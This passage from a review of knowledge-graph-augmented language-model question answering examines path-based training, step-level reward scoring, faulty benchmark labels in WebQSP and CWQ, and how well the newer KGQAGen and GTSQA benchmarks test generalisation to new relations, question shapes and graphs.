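This time accuracy fell as paths got longer, as one would expect. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 2.2 points on average, and its gain was largest at five hops (3.2 points, against 2.0 at three). Stephen and Jha take the larger gain at five hops as a sign that the path reward teaches the model to chain facts. But with 1,000 questions at each length, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance, and they report no run with the answer reward alone for comparison.

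The paper's example of good reasoning is also weaker than claimed. The model must identify which ability mice lost after researchers silenced certain small neurons. According to the paper, the model identifies these cells as local interneurons, links them to the cerebellum, and follows the path from there to movement. But the printed response mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum, and it reaches the correct answer largely by ruling out the other three options.

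The researchers also found responses that named the right entities but gave the wrong relation between them, such as saying that one structure inhibits another when it only modulates it. A reward based on entity words cannot correct these errors.

Reinforcement learning helped much more in chemistry. *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis by Kargil Behl, used a graph of chemical compounds with 90,470 edges. Training used one- and two-hop paths, and the test had 13,499 questions from three-hop paths. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.8% to 52.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 70.4%. A 14-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning alone reached 57.0%. The reward combined correct answers with path coverage, so the 18-point gain from reinforcement learning doesn't show how much the path reward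 contributed. As in the medical study, the test questions came from the same graph as the training questions.

### Learning from worked traces on other benchmarks

Questions that other people wrote are a better test of whether the training transfers. *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2026) used six existing benchmarks to test models fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, served as "teachers" and answered about 3,500 questions from CWQ. In one version they saw only the question, and in the other they also saw the shortest paths between the question's entities and the correct answer in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph.

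The researchers kept only responses with correct answers, which left 3,434 plain traces and 3,886 based on paths. They then fine-tuned eight smaller models, from 360 million to 32 billion parameters, on each set. The models answered the test questions without access to a graph. The plain traces provide a control that the medical study lacks, because they show what a model gains from learning to reason at length without a graph.

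The paper's headline result is a gain of 6 to 14 points for the largest model over its original version, counting a question as correct if any of 16 responses is correct. Zhang and colleagues call this an upper bound, since a user would still need a way to pick the correct response. The table shows the largest model's accuracy with one response per question, with a plain average in the last row.

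| Benchmark | Original model | Asked to think step by step | Plain traces | Path-based traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 42.8% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| ExaQT | 36.2% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| GrailQA | 33.4% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| SimpleQA | 8.7% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Mintaka | 67.4% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| WebQSP | 62.1% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Average | 41.8% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.0% |

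Training on paths made almost no difference to the average score, and asking the original model to think step by step did slightly better. The only clear improvement was on CWQ, the source of the training questions, and training on plain traces produced most of that improvement too. Across eight models and six benchmarks, path-based traces beat plain ones in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and six of those 15 came from a single model with half a billion parameters.

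Zhang and colleagues also report that path-based traces helped most on SimpleQA questions that need three or more hops. They estimated the number of hops by counting the Wikidata relations recorded for each question, and assumed that questions with none needed more than three. The "hard" group therefore includes questions whose number of hops is unknown. The result is also again based on the best of 16 responses.

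### Training a model to judge paths

Developers can train a model to recognise good paths rather than to reason along them. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, did this with UMLS and doctors' notes on intensive care patients. A program followed every path of up to two hops from each medical term in a note, and labelled a path correct if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses.

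Qwen2.5-7B learned to pick the correct path out of ten. Its score, which measures how many words its output shares with the correct path, rose from 19.3 to 52.9 with fine-tuning and to 85.0 with reinforcement learning. When the same model was given a patient's notes and asked for the diagnoses, it scored 13.0 on a similar measure, compared with 21.1 for the untrained model. The best path-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored only slightly higher than the untrained model, at 21.7.

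Results were better on diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. The best path-trained version of Qwen3-8B got 57.0% right, up from 44.2% without training. Path training raised Gemma-7B from 31.1% to 43.4%, but training directly on MedQA raised it to 50.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, which was already the strongest, gained only about one percentage point.

The poor transfer may be partly because a path can end at the right diagnosis without giving a reason for it. For example, one "correct" path connects "Elevated k" (high potassium) to its synonym "K excess" because both belong to a group of terms related to chronic kidney disease. A model can learn such links without learning anything about diagnosis. Word overlap is also a crude measure. In a related task, the model lost credit for answering "Hyperkalemia", the usual medical name, because the reference answer was "K excess".

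Kansal and Jha attribute these results to the lack of a curriculum that builds up from simple facts to longer chains. They didn't test this explanation, and they didn't give their own model the same challenge, since they tested it on the same kind of questions it was trained on. Khatwani and colleagues found that even a model that judged paths well could fail when the task changed.

### Stopping good steps from hiding a bad one

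Some learned judges score each step of a path instead of the whole. *DPRM* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains one on pairs of good and bad paths. The bad paths contain a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a break between two triples. This trains the judge to account for relations and order, which a count of entity words ignores.

If a system adds or averages step scores, good steps can make up for a bad one, a problem that *SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls risk compensation. Suppose a judge gives the three steps of one path a 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 chance of being sound, and gives each of the three steps of another path 0.6. The first path has the higher average (0.63 against 0.60), even though its middle step is very likely wrong. Multiplying the scores reverses the ranking, giving the first path about 0.08 and the second about 0.22.

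SCPRM uses multiplication, written as a sum of logarithms. If $p_t$ is the estimated risk that step $t$ is wrong, a path of $k$ steps scores

$$r_k=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log(1-p_t)+\log w_k$$

Each term in the sum is negative, so later steps can't make up for a bad one. But this also penalises long paths, since every extra step lowers the score. The last term is meant to offset this. It uses a number $w_k$, between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the path so far matches the types of entity that the question calls for. If the question asks which microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) are linked to breast cancer through a gene, the expected types are disease, gene and microRNA, and $w_k$ rises as the path gets closer to this pattern. But $\log w_k$ is never above zero, so a path with a step rated only 10% safe can never score above $\log 0.1$.

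The researchers use this score to guide a search through the graph, so the system still needs the graph when it answers, unlike the models trained on paths. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a correct answer was among the system's top three for 85.0% of medical questions and 82.3% of legal ones. On CWQ, its first answer was correct 73.3% of the time. The best rival systems, which used GPT-4o-mini without extra training, scored 83.1%, 81.3% and 72.8%. The average lead is 1.18 points. On CWQ the lead is only half a point, and SCPRM's results there had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

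The score's two parts mattered more than that small lead suggests. Removing the sum over past steps lowered the results by 9.8 to 12.2 points, and removing $w_k$ lowered them by 6.8 to 12.6. The formula still depends on the judge's estimates, so multiplication won't expose the error if the judge rates a false step as safe.

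## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Most of the gains reported for graph methods come from two benchmarks, WebQSP and CWQ, and both have unreliable answer keys. When researchers audited samples by hand, only about half of the questions passed. A high score mainly shows that a system can reproduce what Freebase contained in 2015. Large differences between two versions of one system are still informative, but a lead of a few points over a system from another paper usually isn't.

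### Where the questions came from

WebQSP began as WebQuestions, a set of 5,810 questions that researchers collected from Google's search suggestions. Crowd workers looked up the answers on the Freebase website. In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) then had five people who knew Freebase write a database query for each question. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", an annotator would choose the entity Meg Griffin, then the relation leading to the actors who have played her, and filters for the series and voice roles.

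The annotators couldn't write a complete query for 1,073 questions. Some were too vague ("where did romans go?"), and others were about things that Freebase doesn't record. The other 4,737 became WebQSP, with 3,098 for training and 1,639 for testing. The annotators wrote queries meant to give the right answer if Freebase were complete and correct, so the recorded answer is whatever Freebase returned. In a check of 50 questions, Yih and colleagues found 94% of the new labels correct, compared with 66% of the crowd workers' answers.

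Talmor and Berant built CWQ by making WebQSP's queries harder (*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, 2018). A program added a second condition to 45% of the queries and replaced an entity with a description of it in another 45%. The remaining queries ask for an extreme, such as the latest founding date, or compare something with a number. The program turned each new query into clumsy English, which a crowd worker then rewrote. For example, a question about which films Robert Pattinson has starred in became "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?"

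ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) contains 34,689 questions, which cost about 11 cents each to produce and have answers computed from Freebase. Any error in the queries it was built from carries over into CWQ, and some of its questions are odd. For example, a question about what to do and see in Vienna became "What building in Vienna, Austria has 50 floors?" Talmor and Berant acknowledge that the mix of questions is artificial.

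Anyone can rerun stored queries when the graph changes, but Freebase shut down in 2016, and WebQSP already used Freebase's last version, from August 2015. Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) tests on them alongside newer sets such as WikiWebQuestions, which moves WebQuestions to Wikidata with new queries.

### What the audit found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets. Two annotators reviewed each question and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52% of 100 WebQSP questions and 49.33% of 300 CWQ questions to be correct. They generally checked 60 questions from each of the other datasets. The paper reports that an average of 57% of questions were correct across datasets, although the figures in its table average about 56%.

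The table shows one example of each kind of fault they found.

| Fault | Dataset | Question | Recorded answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | WebQSP | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" | 2005 | A year, not a place |
| Outdated label | WebQSP | "Who is the president of Peru now?" | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete label | GraphQuestions | Which heraldic supporters are on the British coat of arms? | Lion | Omits the unicorn |
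| Ambiguous question | WebQSP | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" | American football player | Several well-known people and characters have this name |
| Trivial question | FreebaseQA | "Who wrote the 1970 book 'Future Shock'?" | Alvin Toffler | Needs no reasoning |
| Ill-formed question | CWQ | "Which education institution is Bundesrealgymnasium Linz the leader of?" | Hitler Youth, Gestapo, Nazi Party and others | It is a school and doesn't lead other institutions |

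A benchmark can have accurate answers and still not be useful. FreebaseQA had the highest correctness, 98.67%, but GPT-4o answered about 90% of its questions without a graph.

The WebQSP sample is small. With 52 correct questions out of 100, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.52\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{100}}\approx0.52\pm0.10$$

so the true share is probably between 42% and 62%. The same calculation for CWQ gives 44% to 55%. The audit therefore can't show which of the two is worse, but even at the top of its range, more than a third of WebQSP would be faulty.

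These intervals account for sampling error, but not for the auditors' standards or mistakes. The 52% is not directly comparable with the 94% that Yih and colleagues found, because they checked labels that were new at the time, while the audit also counted labels that had since become outdated and questions that were unclear. The auditors can be wrong too. For the WebQSP question about when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, they reject the recorded answer, 1984, because that was his debut, and give 1995 as the correct answer, although he also returned in 2001.

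### What faulty questions do to a comparison

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 52 with correct labels and 48 with wrong ones. System A answers 47 of the 52 correctly, and system B answers 42. If neither system ever matches a wrong label, they score 47% and 42%. Their accuracy on the correctly labelled questions is 90% and 81%, so the wrong labels lower both scores and roughly halve the gap between them.

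If A matches 20 of the wrong labels and B matches 30, A scores 67% and B scores 72%, so the less accurate system ranks first. A system can match a wrong label because the graph contains the same error, or because the system has learned the annotators' habits from the training questions or memorised the answer key.

Outdated labels give graph methods an unfair advantage over a language model alone. A system that reads Freebase will find Humala listed as Peru's president and be marked correct, while a model that names the current president from its own knowledge will be marked wrong. Some of the improvement that papers credit to the graph may therefore come from replacing the model's current facts with outdated ones.

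Faulty labels also make very high scores suspicious. If a share $g$ of the questions is sound and a system scores $S$ overall, it must have matched at least this share of the faulty ones:

$$\frac{S-g}{1-g}$$

Graph-constrained reasoning had a Hit of 92.6% on WebQSP. If 52% of the questions are sound, the system matched a benchmark answer on about 85% or more of the faulty ones, even if it got every sound question right. If 62% are sound, the minimum is about 81%.

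This doesn't prove that the system memorised the test. It can match an incomplete label by giving a correct answer, and it can find an outdated one in the graph. A Hit is also very easy to score when the answer key is long. For a question about "the book" written by Charles Darwin, WebQSP lists 153 answers, 94 of them distinct. Naming any one of them scores a Hit, although its F1 would be only about 0.02. But a score that depends on such matches is a poor measure of how often a user would get a true answer.

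### Exposure during pretraining

Recent models have probably seen these old, public benchmarks during pretraining, according to *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*. A model that remembers the answers will score well whether or not its graph component works, so its score can hide both the benefits and the failures of that component.

It is hard to tell how much memorisation inflates benchmark scores, because a model can give the same correct answer whether it knows the fact or remembers the test question. *LastingBench* (2025) reports that leading models scored as high as 0.41 on HotpotQA without the documents that the questions rely on, and treats this as strong evidence of memorisation. But the models could have learned many of those facts elsewhere. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) instead compares a popular benchmark with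 a rarely used one on the same knowledge graph, though a difference in scores could also mean that one benchmark is harder.

Wrong labels could provide a cleaner test of whether a model has seen the benchmark's answers. For example, the question of where Andy Murray started playing tennis is labeled "2005", and a model that gave that answer without a graph would very likely have seen the label.

### A replacement with faults of its own

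Zhang and colleagues also built KGQAGen, a system that writes new questions from Wikidata and checks them with database queries. It works in three stages:

1. A program picks a starting entity from a list of important Wikipedia topics and collects about 15 of its neighbours in the graph.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts can support a question that needs at least two hops. If not, it names entities to expand, and the program adds more of their neighbours. Once there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, the triples that support them and a query.
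3. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results differ from GPT-4.1's answers, GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts to fix the query. The program discards the question if they still differ.

One question asks for a Nobel Peace Prize nominee who was born in Oberlauda and founded the International Volapük Academy. All three supporting triples connect directly to the answer, Johann Martin Schleyer, so answering it requires combining facts but not following a chain from one entity to another.

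The checks reduced 15,451 questions to 10,787, which form the benchmark KGQAGen-10k. The query shows that Wikidata supports the answer, but the query may differ in meaning from the question. GPT-4.1 wrote both, so the same misinterpretation could affect both. The researchers therefore reviewed 300 questions by hand and found 289 (96.3%) correct.

The table shows how often each system's first answer was correct on the 1,079 test questions. Exact matching compares the wording of the answers. Semantic matching also uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether a differently worded answer means the same thing.

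| System | Exact | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 47.9% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning on Graphs, with Llama-2-7B | 21.3% | 28.9% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning, with GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.8% |
| Think-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| Plan-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o given the supporting triples | 89.6% | 92.2% |

The graph methods improved on GPT-4o by only about 5 to 6 points, while giving it the right triples added about 35 to 42. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the right facts is the main bottleneck. The last row is a very favourable case, though, since the model is given the facts it needs without the irrelevant ones a real search returns.

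*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, the paper behind the competing GTSQA benchmark, criticises both the test questions and the way answers are matched. It finds that 9.4% of the questions contain their own answer word for word. GPT-4o failed on 10.38% of questions even when given the supporting triples (last row of the table). Semantic matching lowers this to 7.8%, so about a quarter of those failures were due to wording.

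The most serious problem is that the graph methods often began their search at one of the answers. KGQAGen records the entity from which it built each question, but not the entities that the question mentions. Zhang and colleagues used the recorded entity as the starting point, and in 70.8% of the test questions it was one of the answers. This leaks the answer to the system, but it could also hurt a method that expects to find the answer at the end of a path, so we can't tell whether the published scores are too high or too low.

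### Matching answers and changing the answering model

Two papers can use the same questions but score the answers differently. WebQSP gives JaMarcus Russell's home town as "Mobile". Under strict exact matching, "Mobile, Alabama" is wrong. Under a common looser rule, also called exact match, the label only has to appear somewhere in the output. This rule accepts "Mobile, Alabama", but it also accepts "not Mobile" or a list of every city in the state. Both rules reject "Australian dollar" when the label is "AUD".

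A language-model judge can recognise such equivalents, but using one may change the size of a gain as well as the scores. In the KGQAGen results, this semantic matching added 9.6 points to GPT-4o's score when the model worked alone, but only 2.6 when it had the supporting triples, presumably because it could copy names from the triples. The apparent benefit of the triples fell from 41.7 points to 34.8 as a result. The judge checked only answers that had failed exact matching, so it could correct unfair rejections but not false matches.

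The model that writes the final answer can affect a score even more. On GTSQA, SubgraphRAG scored 61.6% when GPT-4o-mini generated the answers from its triples and 78.2% when GPT-5-mini did. SubgraphRAG's lead over Reasoning on Graphs grew from 4 points to nearly 11, because the newer model was better at ignoring irrelevant triples.

Changing the setup can reverse a ranking. *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on KGQAGen-10k with GPT-5 as the answering model. Reasoning on Graphs, which had scored 21.3% with Llama-2-7B, scored 88.4%, ahead of graph-constrained reasoning at 86.1%. GPT-5 alone scored 68.0%, more than any graph method had scored in the original exact-match results.

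Those two tests differ in more than the answering model. Georgiev and colleagues reported Hit, while only the first answer counted in the original test. They also gave each system a smaller graph that was certain to contain the necessary facts.

Many studies use only part of the graph because their systems can't search all of Freebase or Wikidata. For CWQ, researchers often use graphs that extend only two hops from the entities in the question, although some questions need four. Removing distant facts makes the search easier, but it can remove the path to the answer. Papers often don't report which graphs they used, so readers may be unable to tell whether a higher score reflects a better method or an easier search.

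## Do the gains hold for new relations, question shapes and graphs?

Knowledge graphs still help language models with kinds of questions absent from training, but usually less than with familiar kinds. Methods that plan paths have trouble with new relations, while SubgraphRAG, which scores triples one by one, has trouble with some new question shapes. There is less evidence on new graphs. Just switching from a reduced copy of Wikidata to the full one lowered two trained retrievers' scores by about 10 points.

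### What can be new about a question

*Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) introduced GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions over Freebase, to test three levels of generalisation. Let $S_q$ be the set of relations, entity types and functions (such as counting) that question $q$ needs, and $S_{train}$ the set of all those that appear in the training questions.

- I.i.d. generalisation (for "independent and identically distributed"): $S_q\subseteq S_{train}$, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions.
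- Compositional generalisation: $S_q\subseteq S_{train}$, but no training question combines these items in the same way.
- Zero-shot generalisation: $S_q\not\subseteq S_{train}$, so the question needs at least one item that training lacked.

Suppose a system has trained on separate questions about where people were born, which country a city is in and which currency a country uses. "Where was Ben born?" is an i.i.d. test, even if Ben is a new name. "Which currency is used where Ben was born?" is a compositional test, and "Where did Ben go to school?" is a zero-shot test.

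A question's shape is how its required triples connect, regardless of which entities and relations they contain. "Which country was Ada born in?" and "Who composed the anthem of Tuvalu?" have the same shape, a line of two hops. "Which company founded by Henry Herbert Collier has its headquarters in Plumstead?" has a different shape because paths from two starting entities meet at the answer. A combination of relations can therefore be new while its shape is familiar. A longer path is also a new shape. The medical models that Kansal and Jha trained on paths of up to three hops were therefore tested on new shapes at four and five hops, though on the same graph. A new graph can have different entities, different names for relations and more or fewer links between facts.

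### Building GTSQA

GTSQA, the benchmark from *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, tests new relations and new shapes separately. The researchers generated its questions in four steps:

1. A program samples a small connected piece of WikiKG2, a reduced copy of Wikidata with 2.5 million entities.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a question that needs a set number of the sampled triples. It also lists the answer, the required triples and the entities that the question mentions, and writes a database query.
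3. The program runs the query and discards the question if the results lack the proposed answer or any of the listed triples.
4. Another language model rewrites the question in more natural English.

About 10% to 25% of the candidates remained. The researchers also checked them against Wikidata as of July 2025 and removed those that relied on outdated facts.

The training set has 30,477 questions and uses 200 relations. The test set has 1,622 questions and includes 168 relations held back from training. Of the test questions, 47.3% have a shape that never occurs in training and 37.2% need an unseen relation. These groups overlap slightly, and 300 questions belong to neither. No test question shares an answer with a training question.

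The test questions are also harder than WebQSP's. About 70% of the test questions have two or more starting entities, and 31% need at least three hops, while no WebQSP question needs more than two. Every starting entity in a test question is needed to find the answer. This isn't true of the training question that asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system can ignore Geffen and still be right.

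Two features of the test set could bias the results. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o-mini answered it correctly twice when given the required triples. That might have favoured questions that suit language models, but it removed only 8 of 1,630 candidates. The machine-written wording is a bigger concern. In one printed example from the training data, rewriting changed a question about a baseball film that Clarence Brown produced into one about a baseball film he directed. Two people reviewed each of 150 test questions, and in 92% of cases both judged that the wording matched or mostly matched the query.

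GTSQA also leaves out questions that require counting, filtering or negation, so it doesn't cover everything that a graph system might face.

### Finding the required triples

The researchers tested several kinds of graph methods and used GPT-5-mini to write every final answer. The table reports Hit and compares the retrieved triples with those the question requires.

| System | Hit | Triple recall | Triple precision | Triples retrieved |
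|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.44 | – | – | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | 41.74 | 36.1% | 37.1% | 3.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.02 | 32.8% | 7.0% | 8.0 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | 56.58 | 40.7% | 27.2% | 6.5 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 67.47 | 54.7% | 24.0% | 72.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.24 | 79.1% | 1.3% | 199.6 |

Every method beat GPT-5-mini alone, and SubgraphRAG more than doubled its score. Differences in how the answers were worded explain little of this gap. When a language model judged the answers instead of a program matching text, GPT-5-mini's score rose to 36.2 and SubgraphRAG's to 79.5, and the ranking stayed the same.

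SubgraphRAG had the highest Hit but the lowest precision. On average, only two or three of its 200 triples were necessary. Plan-on-Graph had the highest precision but helped least. This is probably because GPT-5-mini can ignore irrelevant triples, while one missing triple is enough to break the chain of evidence.

Across the question shapes, triple recall correlated almost perfectly with Hit ($r=0.97$). This is only weak evidence that recall improves answers, since a difficult shape could lower both. The researchers also ran a better test, varying how many triples SubgraphRAG passed to the answering model. GPT-5-mini's answers kept improving up to 500 triples, while the older GPT-4o-mini benefited less from longer lists. Precision therefore matters more with a weaker answering model. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, irrelevant paths lowered a Llama-2 model's score on WebQSP, but they replaced the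 useful paths instead of adding to them.

Think-on-Graph answered 53% of questions correctly, but the triples it retrieved contained a correct answer for only 36%. The correct answers to at least 17% of questions therefore came from elsewhere, presumably GPT-5-mini's memory.

The ranking differs sharply from the one on older benchmarks. The table gives Hit, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model on GTSQA.

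| System | WebQSP | CWQ | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 87.3 | 75.0 | 32.9 |
| Think-on-Graph | 82.6 | 68.5 | 45.7 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | 92.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 85.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| SubgraphRAG | 90.5 | 63.5 | 61.6 |

Plan-on-Graph falls from second on CWQ to last on GTSQA, while Reasoning on Graphs rises from last to second. The paper says that GPT-4o-mini was the answering model on all three benchmarks, but this seems to be a mistake, because the older scores for Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph match published results with GPT-4, and those for Reasoning on Graphs match results with Llama-2-7B. Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph may therefore have done worse on GTSQA partly because they used a weaker answering model. Harder questions probably explain much of the rest of the drop, since Plan-on-Graph did well on GTSQA's one-hop questions but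 often stopped too early on those that needed more hops.

### Which designs fail where

The three trained methods in the table all gained less over GPT-5-mini when a question had an unseen relation or shape than when both were familiar. One example of how new relations cause trouble is the question of who wrote the words to the national anthem of the country that is home to the Nauru reed warbler. Answering it takes three triples. One links the bird to Nauru through the relation "endemic to", another gives the country's anthem, and the last links that anthem to its writer, Margaret Hendrie, through "lyrics by".

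The relation "endemic to" is absent from the training questions. Reasoning on Graphs generates its plans without access to the graph, so its plans instead used relations such as "country of origin" and "native bird", which isn't in the graph. It planned "anthem" and "lyrics by" correctly, but none of its plans could get past the first hop, and it retrieved nothing. SubgraphRAG ranked the three required triples 5th, 8th and 9th out of 200.

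Graph-constrained reasoning found "endemic to" because its decoder can choose only relations in the graph, and it generally handled new relations better than Reasoning on Graphs did. In this case it stopped at the anthem because its paths were limited to two hops to keep indexing practical. Its overall score of 56.58 therefore understates what the design could do with more computing time.

All the systems did badly on questions with three or more starting entities, even when each entity was only one hop from the answer. Agents and path methods mostly explore from each entity separately, so they don't prioritise the nodes where the paths meet. They often retrieve the correct answer without the triples needed to distinguish it from other candidates.

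One such question asks which genre the painter Johan Georg Schwartze shares with the painting by Alexander Ivanov in the Russian Museum. The answer is landscape art. A system has to find a painting that is both by Ivanov and in the museum, then compare its genre with Schwartze's. Graph-constrained reasoning returned two paths from Schwartze, one to landscape art and one to portraits. Both are grounded, but they don't show which genre is shared. Think-on-Graph also searched only from Schwartze.

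On this question, SubgraphRAG identified the painting, *Water and Stones near Palazzuola*. It retrieved the triples for the painting's creator and collection but missed the one for its genre. Reasoning on Graphs retrieved all four required triples and answered correctly in all three runs.

Reasoning on Graphs also outscored SubgraphRAG on most of the unseen shapes, and SubgraphRAG was especially weak when a question required another hop after two paths had met. A planner like Reasoning on Graphs learns a sequence of relations from each starting entity, so it doesn't need to have seen the whole shape. SubgraphRAG's network also learns from the position of triples in the graph, so an unfamiliar arrangement can cause errors. By the researchers' own counts, only 209 training questions (0.7%) have a hop after a meeting point, although they describe this shape as foreign to the training data. More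 training examples of this shape might fix the weakness.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Reasoning on Graphs, SubgraphRAG and graph-constrained reasoning originally trained their systems on the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its answer, because the older benchmarks don't record which triples a question requires. GTSQA records them, so it could measure how well the shortest paths substitute for the required triples.

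In the example about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, the shortest path skips the family links because Gregory is also a saint. A model trained on this shortcut learns to look up the status of the person named in the question, which would give the wrong answer for any saint whose grandchild was never canonized.

Even without a shortcut, there may be many equally short paths, most of them irrelevant. The table gives GTSQA averages by the number of hops a question needs.

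| Hops | Required triples | Triples on shortest paths | Share of required triples on a shortest path | Share of shortest-path triples that are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 90% | 53% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 55% | 30% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 100.4 | 28% | 13% |

Some shortcuts are harmless. For example, one question asks which country contains the administrative region that includes the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge. The expected path goes through the municipality of Emmen to the Netherlands, but Wikidata also links the village directly to the country. To test how often the shortest paths are enough to answer a question, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini all the triples on those paths. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops rose, although it could answer the same questions when given the required triples.

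They then trained each of three retrievers twice, once on shortest paths and once on the required triples. One of the retrievers was SR, an older method in which a small text encoder predicts a path one relation at a time. Scores are averages over three training runs.

| Retriever | Hit, shortest paths | Hit, required triples | Recall, shortest paths | Recall, required triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
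| SR | 45.3 | 51.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 64.2 | 67.5 | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.1 | 78.2 | 75.4% | 79.1% |

Better training targets helped all three retrievers, and the gains are too consistent to be chance. The 95% interval for SubgraphRAG's gain runs from 2.1 to 4.2 points. But the gains are modest, and the retrievers still miss many required triples. The training questions average only 1.5 hops, and the shortest paths are mostly right at that length, so training on longer questions might show a larger effect.

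### Questions that people wrote

SubgraphRAG, a retriever trained only on the machine-written questions in GTSQA, also helped GPT-5-mini answer questions written by people, so it had learned more than the style of its training questions. The test used Mintaka, a set of human-written questions, with Wikidata as the graph. GPT-5-mini scored 79.12 alone and 85.81 with this retriever, nearly as high as with SubgraphRAG trained on Mintaka itself (86.12).

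The result for Reasoning on Graphs is less informative because there was almost no gain to transfer. The method scored 79.69 after training on GTSQA and 79.89 after training on Mintaka, and even the higher score was less than a point above GPT-5-mini's. The paper counts this as successful transfer because the two scores are close.

### New relations and combinations on GrailQA

In *CoG*, Liu and colleagues tested their graph agent on 1,000 GrailQA questions. CoG guides its search with blueprints, which are sequences of relations taken from the training questions, so it might struggle with anything new. The table compares CoG with two agents that don't use blueprints, all three running on GPT-3.5, and with two fine-tuned systems, RnG-KBQA and KG-Agent.

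| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 86.2% | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| KG-Agent | 92.0% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Think-on-Graph | 70.1% | 56.1% | 72.7% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 76.3% | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| CoG | 80.4% | 65.2% | 83.6% |

CoG scored 65.2% on compositional questions, which test new structures more closely than zero-shot questions do. Liu and colleagues present its zero-shot score of 83.6% as evidence that it can handle "unseen structures", but Gu and colleagues define a zero-shot question as one with a new relation, entity type or function, so its structure may be familiar.

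That lower score also doesn't show that CoG handles new combinations poorly, because the compositional questions seem to be harder in general. Think-on-Graph doesn't learn from the training questions, so overlap with them shouldn't affect its score, yet it also did much worse on the compositional group. Comparing the two methods helps account for this difficulty, and CoG's lead was similar in all three groups: 10.3 points on i.i.d. questions, 9.1 on compositional ones and 10.9 on zero-shot ones. Its lead over Plan-on-Graph shrank from 4.1 points on i.i.d. questions to 1.9 on zero-shot ones, but with so few questions this may be chance.

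So CoG kept most of its advantage, though not necessarily because of the blueprints. Removing them lowered its score by 2.8 points on GrailQA as a whole, compared with 4.6 on WebQSP and 5.4 on CWQ. CoG's recovery step, which backtracks when a search stalls, also worked less often on GrailQA, leading to a correct answer in 38.8% of the cases where it ran, compared with 65.4% on WebQSP.

The drop in performance on unfamiliar questions is clearer for the fine-tuned systems. All seven that Liu and colleagues list scored lower on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, by 6 to 23 points, while none of the three agents did. An agent reads the names of the available relations as it searches, so it doesn't need to have seen them in training.

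### Moving to another graph

A decoder that follows a graph's paths can use a new graph as soon as a program builds a new tree for it, but the model may choose irrelevant paths. Luo and colleagues tested graph-constrained reasoning on three more question sets without retraining the model that writes the paths. The table shows how many of 100 questions each system answered correctly.

| Question set | Graph | ChatGPT alone | With graph | GPT-4o-mini alone | With graph |
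|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Freebase | 85 | 92 | 89 | 94 |
| CSQA (common sense) | ConceptNet | 79 | 85 | 91 | 94 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Medical graph based on UMLS | 64 | 66 | 75 | 79 |

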